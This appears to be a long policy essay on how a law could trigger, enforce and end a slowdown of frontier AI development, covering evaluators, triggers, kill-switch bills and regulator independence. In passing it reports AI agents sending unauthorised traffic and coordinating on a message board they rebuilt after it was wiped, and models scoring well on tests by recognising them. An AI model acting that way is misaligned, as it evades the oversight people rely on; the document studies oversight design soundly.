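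Remeasurement works much less well for estimates of risk. A second laboratory can retest a pollution sample to find its true value, but two teams estimating the chance of losing control of an AI system can compare their figures only with each other. Paying those teams to agree might only lead them to the same wrong estimate.

Publishing evidence is a partial substitute. Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and reach their own view. They could then tell careful evaluators from friendly ones, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. By this argument, every cut Anthropic makes to METR's evidence also makes it harder for outsiders to check METR.

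A second opinion can change the answer to whether a threshold has been reached. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That finding makes Gyges's claim that METR can't be a meaningful check look too strong. However, METR published the review on 5 November, so a slowdown that depended on it would have started sixteen weeks after the date the risk report covered.

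### The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed

The AI industry has made a large consequence depend on outside certification before. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI from 2019 gave it rights to OpenAI's technology only until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what became of this clause. A later agreement reportedly tied AGI to a system's ability to earn about $100 billion in profit, a criterion that accountants could measure.

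In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until the panel did so. The companies had opposite interests in the panel's verdict, so each had a reason to want a panel the other did not control. In a slowdown, the developer and a reluctant government may both prefer a score below the threshold, in which case neither has that reason to want an independent panel.

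In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process had not changed, but two months later they rewrote the agreement. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison infers that the clause no longer applies. The panel had lasted six months and apparently had nothing to verify in that time.

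The panel had two weaknesses that an AI law could avoid. First, it could not begin work until OpenAI made a declaration. Whoever measures the threshold for a slowdown should be able to start a test whenever they choose. Second, the parties that stood to win or lose from the panel's verdict could agree to abolish it. They may have had good commercial reasons, since neither would want a multibillion-dollar contract to depend on a disputed definition. A government and its leading AI company could find equally good reasons to drop an inconvenient threshold, and a law could guard against this by requiring a vote in the legislature.

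### What even an independent tester cannot settle

Even an independent test can be imprecise. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of all such tasks, then by the usual statistical standard a score of 87 or more is good evidence that the model's true success rate is above 80 percent, and a score of 72 or less is good evidence that it is below. Scores from 73 to 86, including the disputed 83, are inconclusive. Reducing the margin of error to two percentage points would take about 1,500 tasks. If each one takes a skilled engineer a week, having people try them all once for comparison would take nearly 30 years of work. The legislature could avoid the statistics by defining the threshold as a test score, but whether some models reached it would then depend on luck.

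Tests also become less informative over time. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get almost everything right, and it then can't distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add that a certificate describes a system at one moment, while AI systems keep changing after the test. The measurer would need a supply of new, secret tasks and a rule for retesting a model that gains new tools.

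Measures of progress can also conflict. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests suggested a faster trend in AI capabilities after its Mythos models, while the independent research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026. More access gave METR better evidence for its October assessment, but METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted allowed several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

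A binding threshold is also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistic that tracks something well tends to become unreliable once officials use it to control people. If reaching 80 tasks triggers a stop, a company might divide skills among several models so that none reaches 80 alone. The plants in Gujarat knew in advance when the auditor would come, and could have run their filters harder that day. AI models, too, may behave differently when they recognise a test. Unannounced tests, secret tasks and tests of models working together would help, though each would need updating as companies adapted.

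Cotra thinks the field is not yet ready to verify much about loss of control. The companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may just have learned in training how to score well on it. So Cotra would have outsiders investigate and publish evidence before they certify anything. This is a strong argument against certifying low risk in 2026, but a weaker one against certifying a count of completed tasks, because that is a much simpler claim.

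The people best able to do either job mostly work for the AI companies. A measurer could pay competitive salaries, borrow company staff to run tests under its own supervision, and bar evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after testing it. The last rule would make recruitment harder, because the companies are the obvious next employer for many of these experts. For some years, the measurer would probably be either short of experts or close to the industry.

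The law should specify whether an inconclusive result counts as below or above the threshold. If it counts as below, a company gains from tests that are small, late and hard to interpret. If it counts as above, the company has a reason to give the evaluators more access, more tasks and more time, because only better evidence can show that its model is below the threshold. This stricter rule will wrongly count some models as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI accepted a version of it in August 2026, when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical.

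## Deciding who orders the slowdown and who ends it

Once the evaluators have certified a score, or reported that they can't tell whether a model has reached the threshold, someone has to decide whether the companies must stop. That person can order a needless slowdown or fail to order a necessary one, and the timing of the order depends heavily on how much each mistake would hurt them.

### When stopping is worth it

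Let p be the probability that carrying on would lead to a serious accident, L the loss from that accident, and C the cost of a pause that turns out to have been needless. Carrying on has an expected cost of pL. If a pause would prevent the accident, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Stopping is therefore better when

p > C/(C + L)

With C = 1 and L = 50, the operator should stop once the probability of danger passes 1 in 51, or about 2 percent, so it can be right to stop even when it thinks the model is very probably safe.

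Now suppose the operator bears the full loss of 1 from a needless pause but only 5 of the 50 lost in an accident. It will carry on until p reaches 1 in 6, or about 17 percent. If the evidence puts p at 10 percent, the public's expected loss is 5 from carrying on and 0.9 from stopping. The operator's own expected loss is 0.5 from carrying on and 0.9 from stopping, so it carries on even though it has read the evidence correctly.

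AI companies are in roughly this position, because bankruptcy limits what they can lose in a disaster that hurts everyone. A president may face an election before the danger becomes apparent. A cautious official who feels only a tenth of the losses from delay will make the opposite mistake and stop when the probability of disaster is 1 in 500.

The legislature should therefore tell the operator how to weigh the two losses. In the running example, it has already done so indirectly by setting a limit of one in 10,000. If a year's pause would remove that year's risk, this limit implies that the accident is about 10,000 times as bad as a needless year-long pause. An operator that waited until the risk reached 2 percent would be pursuing its own goal instead of the legislature's.

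The formula also assumes that a pause would prevent all of the expected harm. If it would prevent only a tenth, because developers abroad carry on, then 5 replaces 50 and the right point to stop is again about 17 percent. An operator that waits that long may be ignoring most of the public's losses, or may believe that stopping would achieve little. To help outsiders tell which, the operator could publish its estimate of how much harm a pause would prevent.

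### What a slow decision allows

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. If a decision takes t months, the horizon grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

If the decision to order a slowdown takes three months, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by a factor of about 1.8 in the meantime. A model that could complete 27-hour tasks when the evaluators certified it would have successors completing 48-hour tasks by the time the order arrived. If the decision takes two weeks, task length grows by only about 9 percent.

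Delays in noticing a problem add to delays in deciding what to do. In *WHO CAN SAY NO?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Two months to notice and three to decide would together allow growth of about 2.6 times.

The legislature can compensate for a slow operator by setting a lower threshold. If danger begins at 48-hour tasks and the operator takes three months to decide, the threshold has to be 27 hours. If the operator takes two weeks, the threshold could be about 44 hours. Companies that dislike early thresholds therefore have a reason to want a fast operator. These figures assume that the trend continues and that longer tasks mean more danger, and either assumption could be wrong.

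### Automatic triggers and the right to cancel them

An automatic trigger is the quickest, since the evaluators' certificate starts the slowdown, but it is also easy to set off by accident. A model that can actually complete 77 percent of all relevant tasks will score 80 or more on a random set of 100 about 28 percent of the time. If companies test four such models in a year, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one of them will set off a slowdown.

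A discretionary operator can ask for a second test or take account of an emergency. But development continues until it decides, so opponents of a slowdown only have to keep the discussion going.

A combination avoids much of this. The certificate starts a slowdown at once, and a named body may cancel the slowdown within, say, 14 days if it publishes its reasons. Like the overrides discussed earlier, this keeps some flexibility but makes it uncomfortable to use.

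| Trigger | If nobody decides anything | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The slowdown starts and stays | A misleading test stops useful work |
| Discretionary | Development continues | The operator waits too long |
| Automatic unless cancelled | The slowdown starts | The cancelling body gives in to pressure |

The combination is the best of the three for a short slowdown, because an unnecessary two-week pause does little damage. It still involves judgement, because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, rules move discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. A company that would have lobbied the operator will instead lobby the evaluators for a score just below the trigger, or the cancelling body for an exception.

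Some supporters of a pause would leave even less to judgement. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide ceiling on the computing used in a training run, which modified chips could enforce by stopping any run that reaches it. They prefer computing power to test scores as the trigger because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. An expert panel would revise the ceiling as training methods improve. Using chips would protect enforcement from lobbying but leave it with no way to recognise an emergency, and Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of the hardware isn't ready.

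### Health emergencies

The World Health Organization gives one person, its Director-General, the discretion to declare an outbreak an international emergency after hearing from a committee of experts.

The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014, but Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when the disease had killed more than 900 people. Internal messages that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed that officials had discussed a declaration in early June. They worried that it would anger the affected countries, hurt their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. A needless alarm would have had all these effects, and the officials would have heard about them immediately. An independent panel later judged the delay unjustifiable.

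The expert committee on Covid-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether to declare an emergency. Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited until it met again and declared one on 30 January. In that week confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800, partly because China was testing more people. Another independent panel thought the declaration could have come a week earlier. The panel was more critical of most governments for doing little in February. The WHO can only recommend measures, so an earlier declaration might not have changed much.

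The Director-General can also act against the committee's advice. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox even though nine members opposed it and six supported it. Letting one person make the final decision can break a deadlock, but the result then depends heavily on who that person is.

For many years the WHO also had no alert level short of a full emergency. The panel on Ebola recommended adding an intermediate level, on the reasonable view that officials will delay raising an alert if their only option is to declare a full emergency.

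### A brake on bank lending

Bank regulators have tried using a published guide to inform a discretionary decision. Under international rules agreed in 2010, national authorities can make banks hold extra capital during a lending boom and release it in a downturn. The guide for this countercyclical capital buffer, which authorities may depart from, is based on the gap between the ratio of credit to GDP and its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero while the gap is below 2 percentage points. It then rises in a straight line to 2.5 percent of banks' risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points, so the suggested buffer at a gap of 6 points is 1.25 percent.

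Bank regulators have been slow to raise the countercyclical capital buffer and quick to release it. Raising it annoys banks and borrowers during a boom, when the danger still looks remote, but nearly everyone welcomes its release. Banks usually get up to a year to comply with an increase, whereas a cut takes effect at once. Britain and Sweden cut their buffers to zero within days of each other in March 2020. The United States had nothing to cut because it had never raised its buffer.

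Slowing AI resembles raising the buffer, so an operator with a guide and full discretion would probably brake late and release the brake early. Discretion worked well in Britain, however. The British guide pointed to zero for years because the trend still reflected the credit boom before 2008, but the Bank of England's committee set a buffer of 1 percent. If it had followed the guide automatically, Britain too would have had nothing to release. An AI law could treat the slowdown required by a certified score as a minimum. The operator could then slow development before the score reached the threshold if other evidence was worrying, but would have to publish reasons for doing less than the score required.

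Britain and several other countries now keep a positive buffer in normal times, so they don't have to spot a boom before acting. The AI equivalent would be the routine delay suggested earlier for unusually large training runs. The operator could lengthen that delay when danger rose, which should be easier than ordering a first slowdown.

### Nuclear findings and their consequences

In the nuclear safeguards system, different bodies judge violations and decide on sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and its board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. The board can then report the country to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto them.

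Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council the following February. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the plant became public. Some of that delay was deliberate, because European governments were negotiating with Iran, which suspended enrichment for much of the time. But AI time horizons would double 14 times in a period that long if they kept growing at METR's estimated rate.

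The board reported a breach by North Korea in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until the country tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The board reported Syria in 2011, and the Council did nothing.

Separating the two jobs helps keep an AI score unbiased, but a finding that has no automatic consequence gives opponents a second chance to block the slowdown. If certifying the finding automatically started a two-week slowdown, the political argument would take place while the slowdown was in force.

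### Short halts and long ones

The decision rule also suggests who should be able to start a halt. If stopping one training run for an hour causes a loss of 0.01 instead of 1, and the hour is enough to catch a danger that would cause a loss of 50, then a one-in-5,000 chance of that danger justifies stopping. A junior engineer can have a suspicion that strong, but nobody should halt a whole industry for six months because of it.

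Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *SAFETY FEATURES FOR A CENTRALIZED AGI PROJECT*, describes such a system for a single government project. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately through one designated colleague, who has no contact with the model and so can't be persuaded by it. The staff member would have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within the hour. If they found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official a few hours later. Longer halts would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say. The President could also order a halt.

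Simple arithmetic supports letting many people start a halt and requiring several to extend it. Suppose five people watch a model, and each notices a real danger 70 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time.

| Who must agree | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.8% | 23% |
| Any three of five | 84% | 0.1% |
| All five | 17% | Almost none |

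If one person can order a halt, nearly every real problem will trigger one, but many halts will be needless. That is tolerable if a halt lasts only an hour. Three people can then review what was learned in that hour. The figures are based on the assumption that the five people judge independently. If they all rely on the same faulty monitor, adding people won't help much.

Giving everyone a stop button doesn't guarantee that anyone will press it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes a man who was caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026 for more than twenty minutes while riders passed without pressing the marked button. He later died. Someone on every shift should therefore have a duty to decide whether to stop, even if everyone else has the right to. Staff who can halt a project can also sabotage it, so Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting them only request a halt, but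 thinks immediate authority is safer if danger could develop within hours.

Competing companies need something more, because a company's own staff can't stop its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues would place a supervisor inside each company, with the power to stop a short published list of actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The supervisor could order a brief emergency stop, but only an independent outside body could extend it. The supervisor would also record decisions not to act. Switzerland's bank regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

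For the running example, the orders might look like this:

| Order | Who may start it | Longest duration | Who may extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt one training run | Any engineer or embedded evaluator | 24 hours | The operator's duty officer |
| No company starts a run larger than its last | Automatic, when evaluators certify 80 tasks | 14 days, unless the operator cancels it | The operator's committee |
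| The same limit, extended | The operator's committee | 90 days | The committee, on new evidence |

The durations are guesses, and drills would improve them. Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly argue that a power to stop is unproven until someone has used or tested it.

### The legal power to stop

US officials showed in June 2026 that they could act quickly. Perez describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Fable's public release. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards, but it published neither the order nor its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. The government had used export controls, which govern who may receive a technology, and got a much broader stop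 than it had formally ordered.

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation could resume. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, similarly complains that new proposals for AI "kill switches" leave unclear who would use them, on what, and when.

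The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the House of Representatives in July. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after an incident, such as the system causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or resisting a lawful shutdown. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The company could also go to court. A company that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

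This would be a clear legal power, but mainly for emergencies. The Secretary could act only after an incident, and the listed measures restrict models in use but do not mention the training of new ones. In Britain, ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* sets out a similarly focused clause, which would let ministers direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a similar amendment in the House of Lords. A slowdown needs a different power, which would let the government forbid certain training runs for months even if nothing has gone wrong.

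Companies could grant that power by contract while they wait for a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that such contracts take effect only when a set number of companies have signed, so that no company has to go first. They admit that a company that stood to lose years of work from a stop could withdraw or move the work abroad, and conclude that lasting oversight needs a statute.

### Who carries out the order

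An order also has to reach someone who can act on it. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, explain that the technical means of stopping an AI system exist at many levels, from a single chip to a whole data centre or network. Whoever controls the switch at a given level may not be the system's developer or owner. The operator therefore has to know where the activity is, what the least disruptive way to end it is, and whom to call.

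The developer should act first on a limit on training, since it knows its own runs and can save the work. The company that rents out the computing power should receive the same order and report any large job that continues. An agent that has escaped onto other people's computers is much harder to stop, and stopping it may require several network and cloud companies to act together.

Legal authority to stop an AI system doesn't help if the technical means are missing. Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, of which 1,213 remained in the analysis. In about 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop was possible but absent, those involving fraud and false information mostly lacked someone with the authority to intervene, while those involving physical systems and AI agents mostly lacked the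 technical means. Reported incidents are a skewed sample and language models can misclassify them, but the pattern suggests that a law on AI agents should both require a working way to stop them and name who may use it.

### Ending a slowdown

Companies and investors want a slowdown to end, just as banks want their capital released. But the official who ends the slowdown may be blamed for any later accident, and so has a reason to wait. The WHO kept its Covid-19 emergency in force until May 2023, after fifteen meetings of its expert committee. Nobody knows which pressure would be stronger for AI, so the law should guard against both.

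The evidence for releasing the brake has to concern what went wrong or what nobody yet understood, because the model's score won't fall. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish in advance which tests it must complete, and which doubts it must resolve or openly accept, before its next major step. A repair should also hold up in a trial restart. After OpenAI found that its test agents had been coordinating on a message board, it wiped the board and rebuilt the service behind it. The agents built a new board within days of the tests resuming.

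The company should carry the burden of proof at first, since it has most of the information. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to present a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and a supermajority of the board to approve it. But Hastings-Woodhouse and Westover both accept that nobody can yet make such a case for much more advanced models. On a nine-member board where resuming takes six votes, any four members could then prolong the halt indefinitely.

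The burden of proof could shift over time. For the first 90 days, companies would have to show that the listed problems were solved. After that, the operator could renew the slowdown only by naming the questions still open and showing that someone was working on them. After a year, renewal would need a vote of the legislature. The AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date for orders and no test for restarting. If the Secretary doesn't answer a company's petition within five days, the order stays in force.

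If the operator or the legislature fails to decide by a deadline, the law could loosen the limit by one step instead of ending it. Companies might then be allowed to start training runs up to twice the size of their last. Neither side would get everything it wanted by delaying a decision. Loosening the limit in steps would also help avoid a sudden jump, which could happen if every limit were lifted on one day, because computing power accumulates during a pause. Officials ended the June suspension in stages too, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the method the government had objected to.

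The same operator can reasonably order a slowdown and end it, because it will know the case best. But it may not want to admit that a slowdown was needless, so evaluators who had no part in the original finding should assess the evidence for ending it. The decision to end a slowdown should also be easy to reverse. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let any participating government that alleged a serious breach start a 30-day clock. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. An AI slowdown could likewise return automatically if the original fault reappeared, unless the operator voted to keep it lifted and published its reasons.

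## Keeping the operator independent and answerable

An operator that can halt training at every frontier company will come under pressure from the companies and the government. It needs protection from both, and the public needs a way to correct it when it is wrong. How much protection it gets will depend first on why politicians agree to create it.

### Why politicians give power away

In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that politicians who want people to believe a promise should hand the decision to someone with different preferences and give up the power to take it back. He compared this person to a trustee, who manages property without taking orders from whoever handed it over. A legislature would then have a reason to create a strong operator for the AI brake, with a narrow goal, long terms and a protected budget, but only if it cares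 whether rival states or investors believe it.

A legislature may also delegate because it lacks expertise. Epstein and O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), compared the decision to a company's choice between making a part and buying it. Legislators can write detailed policy themselves, which takes time and knowledge, or leave the details to an agency that may want something different. In major US laws after the Second World War, Congress gave agencies less freedom when the other party held the presidency. A legislature that delegated only because it lacked expertise would hand over the testing of AI models but keep the power to order a stop.

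Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, suggested that legislators delegate for a less flattering reason, to take credit for dealing with a problem while an agency takes the blame for the burdens the solution imposes. That motive would lead them to pass a vague law, perhaps one that requires the operator to keep AI "safe and beneficial" without stating a tolerated risk or a threshold. If a slowdown then hurt a local data centre, the same legislators could complain about the operator and ask it for an exemption.

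Finally, politicians may want to protect a policy from their successors. *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (Moe, 1989) argues that a majority that expects to lose power will tie its agency down with detailed rules and deadlines, so that the next majority can't redirect it. Opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions, and they use those concessions to make the agency ineffective. One of Moe's examples is the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. The commission generally had to invite outsiders, often from the industry concerned, to draft its safety standards. One of the first standards covered swimming pool slides, and a court struck down parts of it in 1978. Congress dropped the drafting requirement in 1981.

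Opponents of an AI slowdown could ask for similar concessions. The operator might have to negotiate its tests with the companies, prove that the benefits of each order exceed the costs, and suspend any order that a company challenged in court. Each demand sounds reasonable, but together they could delay an order by a year. At METR's estimated rate, AI time horizons would double three times during that delay.

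Most laws would reflect several of these motives, but only the Majone motive gives legislators a strong reason to protect the operator from their own interference. A country that created an operator only for the other reasons should therefore not expect rivals to trust it.

### Six protections and how they fail

Appointment rules are meant to keep out people who would simply obey the president or the companies. The law can require the Senate's consent or make the president choose from an expert panel's list. A government can get around such rules by leaving a post empty and giving its work to someone already in office. In 2026 the associate attorney general, Stanley Woodward, took over direct oversight of the Justice Department's antitrust division without Senate consultation, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*.

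Long, staggered terms stop one president from choosing the whole board. The Federal Reserve has seven governors with 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. If nobody leaves early, a president fills two seats in four years. On a seven-member board with terms of T years, a president would fill about 28/T seats in that time. Seven-year terms would give a president four seats, a majority, while ten-year terms would give about three. But members often leave early. Long terms also have a particular drawback in AI, because someone appointed for 14 years in 2012 would have had to judge the models of 2026.

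Protection from removal matters most when the operator is about to do something unpopular. The usual rule lets a president dismiss an official only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty, but a president can look for a pretext or ask the official to resign. Abigail Slater, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, resigned in February 2026 after the White House asked her to (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster*, 2026). Slater had no protection from removal, but even a protected official may prefer to leave quietly.

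A separate budget prevents the legislature from cutting the operator's funding in response to an unwelcome order. The Federal Reserve controls its own budget, but it earns money from its operations, which an AI operator would not. The levy suggested earlier for evaluators could also fund the operator, provided it does not depend on the companies' sales, because then each slowdown might reduce the operator's income.

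Higher pay helps the operator hire people who could work for AI companies. Congress lets several financial regulators pay more than the normal government scale. But no public salary is likely to match shares in a leading AI company, so the operator would also have to attract people who want the job for other reasons.

Officials may also go easy on a company they hope to join, so many countries make them wait before moving to industry. The evidence on this is mixed. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and mostly found tougher enforcement by those who later joined law firms that defend companies, perhaps because toughness showed employers their skill. This is less reassuring for AI, because the lawyers could choose among many firms. If there were only five AI companies, an official who stopped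 one would lose a fifth of the likely employers. The paid waiting period suggested earlier for evaluators seems worth having for the operator's heads too.

### What the Supreme Court decided

In the United States, Congress can no longer count on being able to protect the leaders of a new AI agency from removal by the president. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025 without claiming that she had done anything wrong. Congress had allowed removal only for cause, and the Supreme Court had upheld that rule in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

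According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss any agency head who exercises it. The Court did not fully define executive power, but it included issuing rules for private parties, deciding cases against them within the agency, and suing them on the government's behalf.

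On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. The president had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. By five votes to four, the Court let her stay while she fought the dismissal, because the president had not given her notice and a hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) says the Court also upheld the governors' protection from removal without cause. The cause must reach a "substantial threshold", and courts can review it. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor But Preserves the Fed's Independence* adds that wanting a "more congenial" replacement doesn't qualify.

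Chief Justice Roberts justified the exception on historical grounds, arguing that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which were largely free of presidential control. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* finds this history superficial and concludes that the majority instead made a policy judgement about the harm of political control over interest rates. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy should get an exception. Neither the historical explanation nor the policy one clearly extends to a new AI agency, because it has no founding-era predecessor and the justices have not shown that they consider political control of AI equally harmful.

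The operator of an AI brake would order private companies to stop training models, which looks like executive power on any reading of *Slaughter*. The president could probably dismiss the operator's heads on the day they ordered a slowdown. Congress could not safely solve this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, the Court declined to promise that the Fed's exception would cover new powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and halting training runs has little to do with monetary policy.

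Making the operator a private body may not keep it independent if it has public powers. In 2010 the US Supreme Court struck down part of the removal protection for the board that oversees American auditors, even though Congress had set it up as a private corporation. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, proposes a private board modelled on those that write accounting standards. Such a board could write tests for outside auditors to apply, but someone with legal authority would still have to order the stop.

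Congress can still set rules for how an agency decides. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorums, supermajority votes and Senate consent to appointments, and warns that these can make an agency slow or unable to act. For an AI brake, their effect depends on whether they apply to starting a slowdown or ending one. Suppose an automatic slowdown stays in force until five of seven members vote to cancel it. If a president dismissed three members, the remaining four could not cancel it until the Senate approved a replacement. If starting a slowdown required five votes instead, the same dismissals would prevent one from starting.

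Under the schedule suggested earlier, the automatic order lapses after 14 days unless the committee extends it. For this arrangement, the order would also have to continue while the committee lacked a quorum. Even then, the government's lawyers might not enforce it, because they answer to the president. Congress could also let state governments sue to enforce it, though this would bring its own legal disputes.

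Other countries don't have this constitutional problem. Britain's Parliament could protect an operator's heads from dismissal, but a later Parliament could repeal the protection by a simple majority.

### Kohn on the pressure on the Federal Reserve

Even the Federal Reserve's legal protection may not be enough to keep it independent. Donald Kohn, a former vice chairman, told a Bank of Japan conference on 27 May 2026 that threats to its independence had reached levels not seen since 1951. That year an agreement with the Treasury freed it from holding down the government's borrowing costs. Kohn (2026) distinguished the laws that protect the Federal Reserve from the norms that make those laws work. One norm is that presidents don't dismiss officials over policy disagreements, and in his view President Trump was in effect challenging that norm.

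Kohn found the weak response from Congress troubling. Many Republicans were reluctant to confront the president, and Democrats had not always been comfortable with a bank that put stable prices first. But the Senate's power over appointments seems to have protected someone already in office. In late 2025 the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into whether Jerome Powell, then the chairman, had made false statements to Congress about a building renovation. The department dropped it in April 2026, reportedly because at least one Republican senator would not advance Kevin Warsh's nomination until it did, according to Brookings.

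Kohn thinks central banks should protect themselves by keeping to their mandate, doing the job well and explaining it to legislators and the public. He admits that they have sometimes made themselves easier to attack, as when officials broke ethics rules on trading or banks entered disputes over Brexit and climate policy. An AI operator could keep to its mandate by staying out of arguments about copyright, jobs or the political opinions of chatbots, and it could forbid its staff to own shares in AI companies. Doing the job well is a weaker defence for the operator, because nobody sees an accident that a slowdown prevented.

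Kohn supports less independence for regulation than for monetary policy. Regulation often affects some firms much more than others, so he considers it more political and accepts that elected administrations should have more influence over it. An order to stop training falls on a few named companies, so it resembles bank regulation more than an interest rate decision. Although Kohn strongly defends central bank independence, his argument therefore only partly supports an independent AI operator.

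### Capture in an industry with few companies

Capture, in which a public body serves the interests of those it oversees, is easier in an industry with few companies. If a lenient threshold were worth a total of $10 billion to five developers and did $10 billion of harm spread across 340 million Americans, each developer would gain $2 billion on average, enough to justify a large lobbying effort alone. Each American would lose about $30, and hardly anyone would write to object. The companies also know most of the facts, and an operator that learns from them what a normal training run looks like may adopt their views without any bribe or promise of a job.

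An industry can have enough companies for fierce competition but too few to protect the operator from capture. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that the country was lucky to have "at least five frontier AI labs" and that concentration did not seem to be a problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But an operator that depends on five companies for information has a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with any of them.

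Competition among the companies offers some protection, since each has a reason to report any favour the operator does for a rival. But they have no such reason to report a lenient rule that helps them all. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a formal place in its negotiations. A funded advocate for caution could play this part for AI, with security clearance and the right to ask the operator for a slowdown. Public interest groups can also be captured, so the law should let several compete for the role.

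Leading companies might also capture the operator to bring about a slowdown, which could help them keep their lead. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration described the companies' request for antitrust protection as digging a moat. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

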